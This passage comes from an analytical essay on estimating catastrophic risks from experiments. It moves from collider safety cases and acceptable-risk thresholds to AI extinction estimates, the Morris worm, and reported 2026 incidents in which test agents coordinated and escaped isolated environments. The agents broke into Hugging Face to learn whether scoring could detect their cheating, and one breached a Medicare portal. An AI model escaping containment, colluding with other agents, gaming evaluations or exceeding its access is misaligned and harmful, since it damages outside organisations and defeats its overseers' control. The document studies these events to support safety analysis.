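Cost-benefit analysis does no better. Richard Posner, a federal judge, tried it for RHIC in a 2004 book. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, guessed at a risk of 1 in 10 million per year, and calculated that the machine would be a net loss to society of $100 million. Johnson replaced two of Posner's guesses with equally reasonable ones and got a net benefit of $1.1 billion.

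American courts sometimes stop dangerous activities before anyone gets hurt. In 1946 an appeals court stopped a mine from removing the pillars of coal that held up a Kentucky mountainside above a railway, although a landslide was unlikely to hit a train. The judges wrote, "A court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds." Taken literally, this rule would also forbid the railway and most other modern activities, because they too carry some risk of death.

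Johnson proposes that judges who can't evaluate the science should examine the scientists instead. They could ask how new the theory is, how often similar assurances have failed, whether the laboratory discourages dissent, and who gains from a favourable answer. Courts are good at questions like these and can order people to hand over documents. Johnson thinks CERN would come out of such an inquiry rather badly, though he takes no position on whether a judge should have stopped the LHC.

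A project's ambitious staff, schedule and common view of its critics can sensibly guide how closely a judge examines its safety argument, but they are poor evidence of whether the argument is right, because almost every large project has them. A judge who relied on these signs alone would stop safe experiments along with dangerous ones, and might approve a dangerous experiment that lacked them.

### The states that authorised it

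Unlike the Manhattan Project, the LHC had the open approval of many governments. CERN's council, in which each member state has one vote, approved its construction in December 1994. (Johnson gives 1991, when the council had endorsed only the idea.) CERN had 19 member states at the time, all European, and Bulgaria joined before the machine was ready. The United States contributed money and equipment but was only an observer.

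All of these governments answered to voters, and together they represented about 7% of the world's population. The other 93% had no say, though they would have shared the Earth's fate. The council approved the budget and scientific programme in 1994, seven years before anyone suggested that the LHC could make black holes, so it can't have been accepting that risk. It could still have stopped the LHC in 2008, when its scientific advisers had the safety report, but by then the member states had spent billions on the machine.

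### What the machine has shown since

Ellis told his colleagues in August 2008 that the best way to end the argument was to get the LHC working. "Within a few weeks time, we will know that LSAG was right," he said, referring to his own safety group. That September, before the LHC had produced any collisions, a faulty electrical connection let a large amount of liquid helium escape and tore magnets from their anchors in the concrete floor. The accident involved no exotic physics, but repairs took more than a year.

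The LHC produced its first collisions in November 2009, and CERN raised the energy in stages, to 7 TeV in 2010, 13 TeV in 2015 and 13.6 TeV in 2022. Plaga had asked for roughly this gradual approach, although CERN took it for engineering reasons. In 2012 physicists at the LHC discovered the Higgs boson, the particle they had most hoped to find. They have also searched for microscopic black holes but found none, so the prediction that the LHC would produce one per second now looks wrong.

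The years of operation are evidence against the faster disasters, but almost no evidence against the slow ones. The machine has never quite reached its design energy of 14 TeV, but it has run close to it for far longer than Rössler's five years. Johnson pointed out that Ellis must have known the limits of this evidence, because a black hole that needed at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth would be undetectable after a few weeks. It would be just as undetectable today. The reason not to worry about it is still that white dwarfs have survived the same collisions for a billion years or more, as Giddings and Mangano argued before the machine started.

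## How far a safety calculation can be trusted, and how small a risk must be

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, at a conference in Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the LHC below 10⁻⁴⁰. That is roughly the chance of winning a 1-in-100-million lottery five times in a row with one ticket each time. Physicists have never published odds for the disaster, and Mangano gave his figure in speech, so it would be unfair to hold him to the exponent. But nobody can be that sure a long physics paper is correct. However unlikely the evidence from white dwarfs makes the disaster look, a mistake somewhere in his paper with Giddings is far more likely.

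### The risk that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from this. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its authors calculated that figure on the assumption that their argument is sound. *Argument failure* is the possibility that it isn't, because of a mistake in its theory, its model or its calculations. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

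P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The total risk is the chance that the argument is sound times the risk if it is sound, plus the chance that it is flawed times the risk if it is flawed.

Suppose the report looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that the chance of a catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The chance that the report is sound and a catastrophe happens anyway is just under one in a billion. The chance that the report is flawed and a catastrophe happens is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is therefore about a thousand times the report's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Reducing the report's figure to one in a trillion would make almost no difference to the total.

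The same goes for claims of impossibility. When Bethe said that igniting the atmosphere was simply impossible, he was setting the first half of the sum to zero, but not the second. The second half was probably minute here too, because the bomb fell so far short of what ignition would need.

This correction matters only for very small risks. If the calculated risk is 10%, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the argument hardly changes the estimate.

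### How often careful people get it wrong

An astronomer predicts whether an asteroid will hit the Earth by taking a theory of gravity, building a model that includes some bodies and ignores others, and doing the calculations. The theory, the model or the calculations can be wrong, and Ord and colleagues collected examples of each.

Mistakes in calculation are common even when lives depend on the answer. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance that people assessing risks will get a simple calculation wrong. The chance of an error grows with the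 number of steps. The CERN theorists who assessed strangelets at RHIC needed about 30 steps to show that the risk was below two in a billion per year. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

Theories fail less often, but the errors can be very large. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, about a hundred times too young. No one yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth from inside.

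The best-known failure of a model came in the Castle Bravo test, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The planners expected about 6 megatons, but the yield was 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Fallout sickened people on nearby atolls, and the authorities evacuated more than 230 of them (National Security Archive, *Castle BRAVO at 70*, 2024). The fallout also reached 23 Japanese fishermen whose boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area. One of them died that September of a liver ailment that the radiation may have made worse. The full explanation of the error was still secret in 2014, but Ord and colleagues attribute it to a model that was too narrow. The designers understood the relevant theory but left out something that mattered.

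Castle Bravo shows that excellent physicists can badly misjudge a dangerous experiment, but it is weaker evidence against the ignition calculation than it looks. The forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.5. An error that large would have been disastrous with a safety margin of two, but the ignition calculation had a margin of about 100 million.

Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate how often scientific papers are seriously wrong. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. The true rate of serious error is probably higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted. However, Ord and colleagues acknowledge that physics may be more reliable than medicine.

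### If the argument fails, how bad is it?

There is much less evidence about the other number in the sum, the risk if the argument is flawed. People often reach a true conclusion by a bad argument. For example, a schoolchild's mistake in proving that a bridge will stand doesn't make the bridge more likely to fall.

Ord and colleagues applied their method to the LHC. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths to run it, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance that the safety case was flawed and disaster followed would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, and concluded that CERN's report should not be the final word.

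That seems too pessimistic about the LHC. Someone who found a mistake in the white-dwarf calculation would still have strong reasons to expect black holes to evaporate. Giddings and Mangano designed their case so that if one part failed, another would still support it, and Ord and colleagues praise them for this. But Ord and colleagues' general point still holds, because the case is then strong because it has several arguments, and a tiny risk estimate from one of them adds very little.

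Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they see no plausible way for it to do so, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. They also allow for error in their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

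### A hundred and twenty deaths

Estimating a risk doesn't settle whether to take it. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Adrian Kent complained that no one seemed to have seriously asked how unlikely a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead.

The CERN theorists' main result was that RHIC had less than a 2 in 100 million chance of quickly destroying the Earth over its ten-year life. Kent multiplied this limit by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The most cautious assumptions in Brookhaven's own review gave a limit of 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would have authorised a collider certain to kill 120 people.

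These figures are upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower. If current theory is right, it is zero. But anyone who relies on the limit alone, as some physicists did, has to be willing to go ahead even if the risk is as high as the limit.

Some of the physicists had misread their own results. The CERN theorists wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but their upper limit on the risk, two in a billion per year, would have allowed a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time. The first version of the Brookhaven review said a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Jaffe and his co-authors removed the phrase after Kent objected, and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked the government to reconsider its approval in light of the revision.

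Kent looked for a better standard in the British rules on nuclear waste. These required operators to keep reducing the risk to the people living nearest a site until it was below one in a million per year, even though an accident would typically kill fewer than ten people. Scaled up to the whole population, the rule gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year for a risk of killing everyone. If future generations count equally, and humanity would otherwise last a billion years at its present numbers, the limit falls to 10⁻²².

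Such a standard is very hard to meet by argument. If a safety case has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 10⁻¹² to keep the total under 10⁻¹⁵. Only an experiment that nobody had much reason to fear could pass. Kent replies that more theoretical work and a cautious first stage could have tightened the limits for RHIC considerably. That is probably right, but 10⁻¹⁵ was still six orders of magnitude away.

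Álvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN theorists, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Each person's risk was indeed small, about the same as a typical American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack, which most people ignore. But regulators routinely add up small individual risks, because a risk too small for any one person to worry about can still kill many people.

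Others at the laboratories proposed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion per year. Kent objected that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year would get little sympathy by pointing out that everyone dies of something. He agreed that a valuable experiment might justify a higher risk, but then its supporters have to say that the risk is worth taking, not that it is negligible. Bostrom says the risk is worth taking for superintelligence, while companies that call their models safe are closer to saying that the risk is negligible.

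### Only survivors can look back

The Earth's survival under natural cosmic rays is less reassuring than it seems, because nobody would be here to observe it if they had destroyed the planet. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that even if something sterilised the average region of space every 10,000 years, we would still find ourselves on a planet that had been lucky so far.

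The survival of objects whose destruction would not have killed us is better evidence of safety than our own survival, since we could not have observed a catastrophe that killed us. The planets from Mercury to Neptune have all survived for 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see many stars older than 10 billion years. This is good evidence against dangerous black holes and strangelets. Vacuum decay is harder to rule out this way, because its bubble would travel at the speed of light and kill observers at the moment they could first see it.

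Tegmark and Bostrom used the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that vacuum decay strikes a given place less than about once in a billion years. According to the Brookhaven review, natural collisions would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator. Combining the two figures gave a risk from accelerators of less than 10⁻¹² per year.

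Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, found a serious mistake in the first version of this argument. Kent explained that an asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed, so a high rate of asteroid strikes would make survivors rarer but would not make early planets any more common among them. The Earth's late formation is therefore not evidence about that rate. The reasoning works for vacuum decay because a bubble would also destroy places where planets would have formed. In a revised version, Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent for spotting loopholes and used evidence from other planets and stars for most of the other dangers.

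Kent also argued that the factor of 1,000 might be only 10 on cautious assumptions, and that even a risk of 10⁻¹² is not obviously small enough when the whole human race is at stake. So the correction to a flawed argument needed correcting too, as Ord and his co-authors would expect. But nobody discovered in either case that the accelerators were dangerous.

None of this transfers easily to AI. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limit generally doesn't cover disasters that become possible only with new technology, and training a language model has no natural precedent. The selection effect also makes past AI releases less reassuring, since nobody could look back on one that had killed everyone. Smaller accidents are better evidence of how safe the technology is, because people survive to count them.

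### A Compton constant for AI

In May 2025 Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that humans will lose control of a superintelligent AI. He calculated a 90% chance that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He hoped that if several companies did the calculation and agreed on the result, they would create enough political will for global safety rules.

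The name is unfortunate, because Compton probably never calculated his figure of three in a million. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe about it through a colleague. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and thought it was far too large.

A more serious objection is that no theory supports a number of this kind. The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition knew how much energy fission releases and how quickly hot air loses heat. Nobody knows a comparable threshold for losing control of an AI, or a law that connects how a model is trained with the goals it ends up with. Two competent teams could therefore make different but defensible assumptions and arrive at estimates of 90% and 1%, and no measurement available today could show which was right.

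The possibility that an argument is wrong also matters when the estimated risk is high, but there it lowers the estimate. Suppose there is an even chance that the reasoning behind a 90% risk estimate is wrong, and that the risk in that case is 5%. The total risk is then 47.5%, which nearly halves the original estimate but is still a risk that almost nobody would accept.

Tegmark's request that companies publish a safety calculation is more useful than his own number, because they would have to write down their assumptions, and outsiders could then challenge them.

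### What the experts guess

Without a theory, people ask experts to estimate the risk. Thousands of published AI researchers answered a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of something like human extinction, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One of the four versions of the question produced a median of 10%, so a change of wording was enough to double the answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* was much more critical of the survey.

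Individuals differ far more than the medians suggest. Yampolskiy is nearly certain of extinction, while the sceptics would not give a number at all. The estimates also cover different outcomes and periods. An average of them would measure expert opinion and only very indirectly reflect the risk from AI.

Still, a government can't wait for perfect risk estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned NASA before the 1986 launch that killed its crew. They had no large trials to draw on either. Rough expert judgement is often all there is, and carrying on as before is also a choice. But the *Challenger* engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights and knew how a seal could destroy the shuttle. Their judgement about a particular part is easier to trust than one about humanity's future.

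Expert forecasts of smaller disasters can be more useful because they can be checked against what happens. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, said 70% (Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). These figures don't directly measure the risk of extinction, but forecasters who do badly on moderate disasters don't deserve much trust when they forecast extinction.

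The formula for argument failure raises the risk estimates of confident optimists the most. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI is a normal technology, and puts the risk of extinction at one in a million if that is right and at the survey's 5% if it is wrong. Their total risk estimate is then about 0.1 × 5%, or 1 in 200. To get down to one in a million, they would need to be almost completely certain of an argument about economics and institutions, and few such arguments deserve that much confidence.

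### Two per cent, thirty-five times

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was working on AI safety at OpenAI when he wrote *Should GPT exist?* (2023). In it, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

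Some readers took this for an estimate of the danger. The following month, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson pointed out that he had only said what risk he would tolerate. He then estimated the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, which was also about 2%. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. In December, in *On being wrong about AI*, he joked that he had reached his estimate by taking the geometric mean of about 50%, which his most worried friends might consider sane, and about 0.1%, which everyone else might consider sane.

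It helps to distinguish the probability of catastrophe from a person's Faust parameter, the highest probability they would accept in exchange for answers to the deepest questions, because people who agree about the danger can still disagree about how much of it to accept. But a Faust parameter is a personal preference. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and someone who cares little for the deepest questions of physics might not risk one death for the answers. Aaronson's willingness to take that risk doesn't give him or his employer a reason to impose it on people who would refuse it.

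Häggström warns about using the 2% figure to judge each new model. If that risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every rival's model. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98 to the power *n*. That chance is 50.3% after 34 releases and 49.3% after 35, when catastrophe becomes more likely than not.

| Risk per release | After 10 releases | After 35 releases | After 100 releases |
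|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18.3% | 50.7% | 86.7% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 29.7% | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 9.5% |

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the risk from each release is independent. Perhaps AI is either easy or very hard to control, and whichever is true applies to every model. In the extreme case, there is a 2% chance that the first release kills everyone and no further risk if it doesn't, so the total stays at 2% however many releases follow. The truth is probably somewhere between this case and full independence. Later models will also be more capable, which could make each one riskier than the last.

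A Faust parameter makes more sense as a risk budget for the whole enterprise. If the acceptable total is 2%, spread evenly over 35 independent releases, each release can carry a risk of about 1 in 1,700. The same applies to training runs if the danger begins before release. Somebody would then have to divide the budget among competing companies, which no company can do alone.

### Where multiplication stops helping

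Kent's way of counting expected deaths looks even more severe when applied to AI. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he refuses to call such a risk forbidden on that basis alone.

His hesitation goes back to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal life outweighs any earthly loss. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous stake can justify almost anything. Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people might live on Earth in future. If they are counted, the same one-in-a-million risk amounts to 10 billion expected deaths. With his larger estimates, which include the settlement of other galaxies, even a risk of 10⁻³⁰ can amount to trillions. Crossing the road probably carries a risk greater than 10⁻³⁰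 of setting off a global catastrophe, and people have to cross roads. Häggström has come to think it impractical to bring future generations into this argument, since the danger to people alive now is reason enough to worry.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* gives a simpler answer, that Pascal's problem concerns tiny probabilities and the ones people claim for AI risk are far larger. At 5%, or even 0.5%, the risk matters without any appeal to exotic decision theory or distant descendants. This won't persuade a sceptic who thinks the true figure is one in a billion, but the sceptic has to defend that figure against the possibility of being wrong, which will be difficult.

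Critics of frontier training can make their case without adopting Kent's figure of 10⁻¹⁵ or settling how small a risk must be, because the risk estimates that many developers give are far above any limit that a regulator has applied to a power station or a waste site.

### What a credible bound would need

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not have to predict exactly how nitrogen would behave, because the bomb was too weak for the details to matter. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to show that a model couldn't do serious damage even if it tried, perhaps because it couldn't escape its computing environment or run for long unnoticed. But the developer would have to show this before training gave the model its abilities. A developer could come closer by training in short stages, testing after each one, and stopping at a level of ability it had announced in advance. It would then need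 to predict only the next stage, though it would also need tests that the model couldn't recognise and fool.

A single argument would not be enough. Suppose a developer argues that its model is too weak to escape, that the containment would hold anyway, and that the model would not try to cause harm. If each argument has an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if all three depend on the same tests, a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could make them fail together, and the chance of that would be close to 1 in 100. Adding more arguments that depend on those tests would hardly reduce that chance.

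The developer should also make predictions that outsiders can check. If its reasoning implies one containment breach in a thousand tests but twenty occur, nobody should believe its estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team try to assess the risk objectively while a "red" team tries to show that the danger is real. Kent proposes involving experts with no stake in the experiment and agreeing on the acceptable risk well before anyone wants to start. Otherwise it is too easy to decide that whatever limit the calculation produces is low enough.

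It is hard to see how a developer could now justify an estimate as low as one in a million for the risk that a model more capable than the developer's own staff would kill everyone. An estimate of one in 1,000 might be defensible for some training runs, but with eight billion people at risk, that would still mean eight million expected deaths.

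## Tests that harmed outsiders: the Morris worm and the AI agent incidents of 2026

The Morris worm of 1988 and the AI agent incidents of 2026 are evidence that a test can harm outsiders before anyone has released a product. Experience can settle that question, although nobody can use it to check an estimate of the risk of extinction. The Trinity test and the LHC are less helpful as evidence of harm to outsiders, because the disasters their physicists had considered never happened.

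### A program that copied itself too often

By the autumn of 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, had found several security weaknesses in computers on the internet, which then linked about 60,000 machines and mainly served researchers. In October he began writing a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. He wanted to show how poor the network's security was, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal.

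Morris meant the worm to spread widely without attracting attention. It was supposed to use very little computing time, and before copying itself onto a computer it checked whether a copy was already there. But he worried that programmers would stop the worm by making their computers always answer yes to this check, so he had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often copies would check the same computer. A computer that answered yes 70 times would end up with about ten extra copies, all competing for its processor. Shutting the computer down would have removed them, but people typically did that only every week or two.

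He released the worm on 2 November from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to hide that it came from Cornell. The US General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, dated the first reports to nine that evening (GAO, 1989), and by early morning the worm had reached thousands of machines. Many crashed or stopped responding. When Morris realised what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they eventually sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help.

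Computer scientists, mostly at universities, had cleared the worm from most sites by Friday evening, two days after the launch. But Spafford wrote in *The Internet Worm Incident*, a Purdue University analysis, that the disruption to normal work and connections lasted for many days, and that some sites had reportedly still not reconnected their computers almost a month later.

### The figure of 6,000 machines

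Most accounts say that the worm infected about 6,000 computers, but nobody counted them. GAO traced the number to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at MIT. Somebody apparently applied that share to the whole internet, and the press repeated the result. The calculation was unsound because other sites didn't have the same proportion of vulnerable machines as MIT. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users over the internet estimated 1,000 to 3,000. That may be too low, since the survey could easily have missed sites that had disconnected from the network.

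The cost estimates are even less reliable. The same researcher put the total between $100,000 and $10 million. NASA's Ames Research Center reported losses of $72,500 and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported $100,000, so if both figures are correct, the bottom of that range is too low. A computer security industry association claimed about $96 million. Even with 6,000 infected machines, that would be $16,000 per machine, mostly for staff time. *WORM Commision Finds Morris Responsible* (Geymont, 1989) reports that a commission at Cornell called the claim grossly exaggerated and self-serving.

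The worm didn't destroy files, intercept mail or reveal anyone's data, so the harm was almost entirely lost time. But experts told GAO that with a few changes it could have erased files, or altered them for weeks without being noticed. The damage was modest because of what Morris had chosen to write, and nothing about the network would have stopped a more destructive program from spreading just as far.

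### What was an accident and what wasn't

Morris launched the worm deliberately, though its speed and the damage it did were accidents. He wrote it to enter computers without their owners' permission, made it hard to detect, and disguised where it came from. His defenders have called it a software experiment that went wrong, and one friend told eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* that he was "a curious guy who accidentally opened a Pandora's box". These descriptions are only partly true, because the worm would have used other people's machines without permission even if it had worked exactly as he planned.

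Cornell's commission took much the same view. Its members were a university vice-president, four professors and a university lawyer, and they based their findings on Morris's computer files, telephone records and technical reports from other universities (Tech Insider's *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* reproduces a summary). Although they all worked for Cornell, which had an interest in the outcome, they called the release "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences". They also refused to treat it as a public service for exposing weak security, because people in the field already knew about such weaknesses.

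Morris declined to speak to the commission, so it had to guess at his motives. It suggested that the worm might simply have been the "unfocused intellectual meanderings of a hacker", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus*. The commission also concluded that the worm was not the act of a criminal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank*.

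In 1988 no federal law dealt specifically with self-copying programs, and lawyers weren't sure whether slowing a computer down was a crime. Prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which punished anyone who intentionally entered certain computers without authorisation and caused a loss of $1,000 or more. A jury convicted him, and in May 1990 the trial court sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

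On appeal, Morris argued that the government should have had to prove he meant to do damage. The Second Circuit disagreed, holding that the word "intentionally" applied to entering the computers and not to the harm that followed. So a person who deliberately enters other people's computers can't escape conviction by showing that the damage was a mistake. This rule seems right for a case like Morris's, but it applies only when the entry was deliberate.

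Morris might have discovered his mistake without harming anybody by running the worm on a few spare computers with no outside connection. A small network would have understated how fast the worm spread, because fewer copies would have been checking whether a machine was already infected. But it would probably have shown copies piling up on each machine, which was the problem he was trying to avoid. He could also have shown the design to the other graduate students with whom he had been discussing network security, and any of them might have questioned his choice of one in seven. Neither precaution would have given him permission to use strangers' computers, though, and a successful trial might only have made him more confident about the launch.

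### Somebody to call

In November 1988, people who noticed the worm often didn't know whom to tell. Some sites disconnected from the internet to protect themselves and then couldn't receive repair instructions. Los Alamos, which had no expert in the affected software on site, got conflicting advice and struggled to work out which repair was reliable.

Within about two weeks, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which had funded the network's earliest version, founded the first Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. Five people coordinated its work, and more than 100 specialists agreed to be on call. The team could make recommendations but could not enforce them. The Department of Energy began setting up a similar centre at Livermore in February 1989, and GAO recommended creating a group of federal agencies to set security policy for the whole internet.

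These were sensible reforms, of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience, but they all dealt with what happens after a program starts spreading. A technical board for the internet also issued a statement that month condemning anyone who deliberately disrupted the network. None of these measures required a student to show a self-copying program to someone else before running it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

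The obvious lesson of the 1988 Morris worm was to test dangerous programs in isolation, and OpenAI was trying to do that in July 2026. It was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems, to measure how well several models could attack software. The agents worked on isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, because safeguards that make a model refuse to attack software would hide how well it can do so.

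The restrictions failed, and the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company whose only connection to OpenAI's test was that its platform may have held related material. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026). Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the exchange on 17 July comes from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

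| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal OpenAI service |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving messages and using the internet |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload the internal service, and OpenAI's security team responds |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, but agents regain internet access |
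| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

The charge is about training, so the May entries matter most. Agents first got onto the internet while OpenAI was still training them, more than six weeks before the break-in. There is no sign that they harmed anyone that day, but they were already outside the environment OpenAI thought they were in.

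OpenAI's experiment went wrong in a small way first, so the company, unlike Morris, could have stopped to find out why. The security team closed the gap it knew about and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. The leaders handling the problem in July didn't know about the messages between agents or what they meant, although another team had seen some of them in May.

#### What the attack cost Hugging Face

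Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's passwords and keys. The company found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. OpenAI later reported that some agents had copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Agents had also entered an application that a customer was running on Modal, another AI cloud platform, and used four accounts on four other services.

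Hugging Face's staff worked around the clock to remove the intruders, rebuild machines and replace credentials, and they reported the attack to the police. To understand the attack, they had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They tried commercial frontier models first, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. OpenAI had turned off safeguards of the same general kind for the attacker. Hugging Face's staff eventually used a model with freely available parameters on their own computers.

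#### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They took no payment and read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

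Their findings corrected OpenAI's first account, given in July, that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. Within four hours of the first message on their shared board, the agents had worked out a way to generate answers, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, in case it could detect that they had cheated. But OpenAI's version of the scoring didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

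The investigators could say less about whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had limited their inquiry to the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. The inquiry excluded the quality of the company's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the events in May. Although OpenAI set these limits, the inquiry was in some respects more independent than the scrutiny CERN arranged for its collider, since the investigators came from outside the company and published embarrassing details. But it began only after the harm had occurred.

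#### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a "warning shot". It blamed several weaknesses in its training. The agents had learned to cheat on difficult tasks and to keep trying when a task seemed impossible. The 898 problems included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and those accounted for 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another.

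OpenAI also had monitoring that checks a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running it on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but the estimate is slightly optimistic because OpenAI had by then improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

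OpenAI also repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and the model's tendency to break into computer infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. If that result is roughly right, the model was far more dangerous to outsiders during the test than it would have been as a product. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not cover the period when the model has the fewest safeguards.

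### Smaller cases and slow disclosures

In June 2026 another OpenAI agent got past the access controls on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It reached public and non-public files, according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the direct effects were minor but that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He raised the matter with Sam Altman and ordered a forensic investigation, as Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reported. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show delays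 within the Australian government too.

This incident is better evidence about disclosure than about damage. Hugging Face detected its intruders within days, so it could defend itself before it knew who they were. Australia depended on the developer to tell it that anything had happened. A small organisation with no security staff would also depend on the developer, and might never find out.

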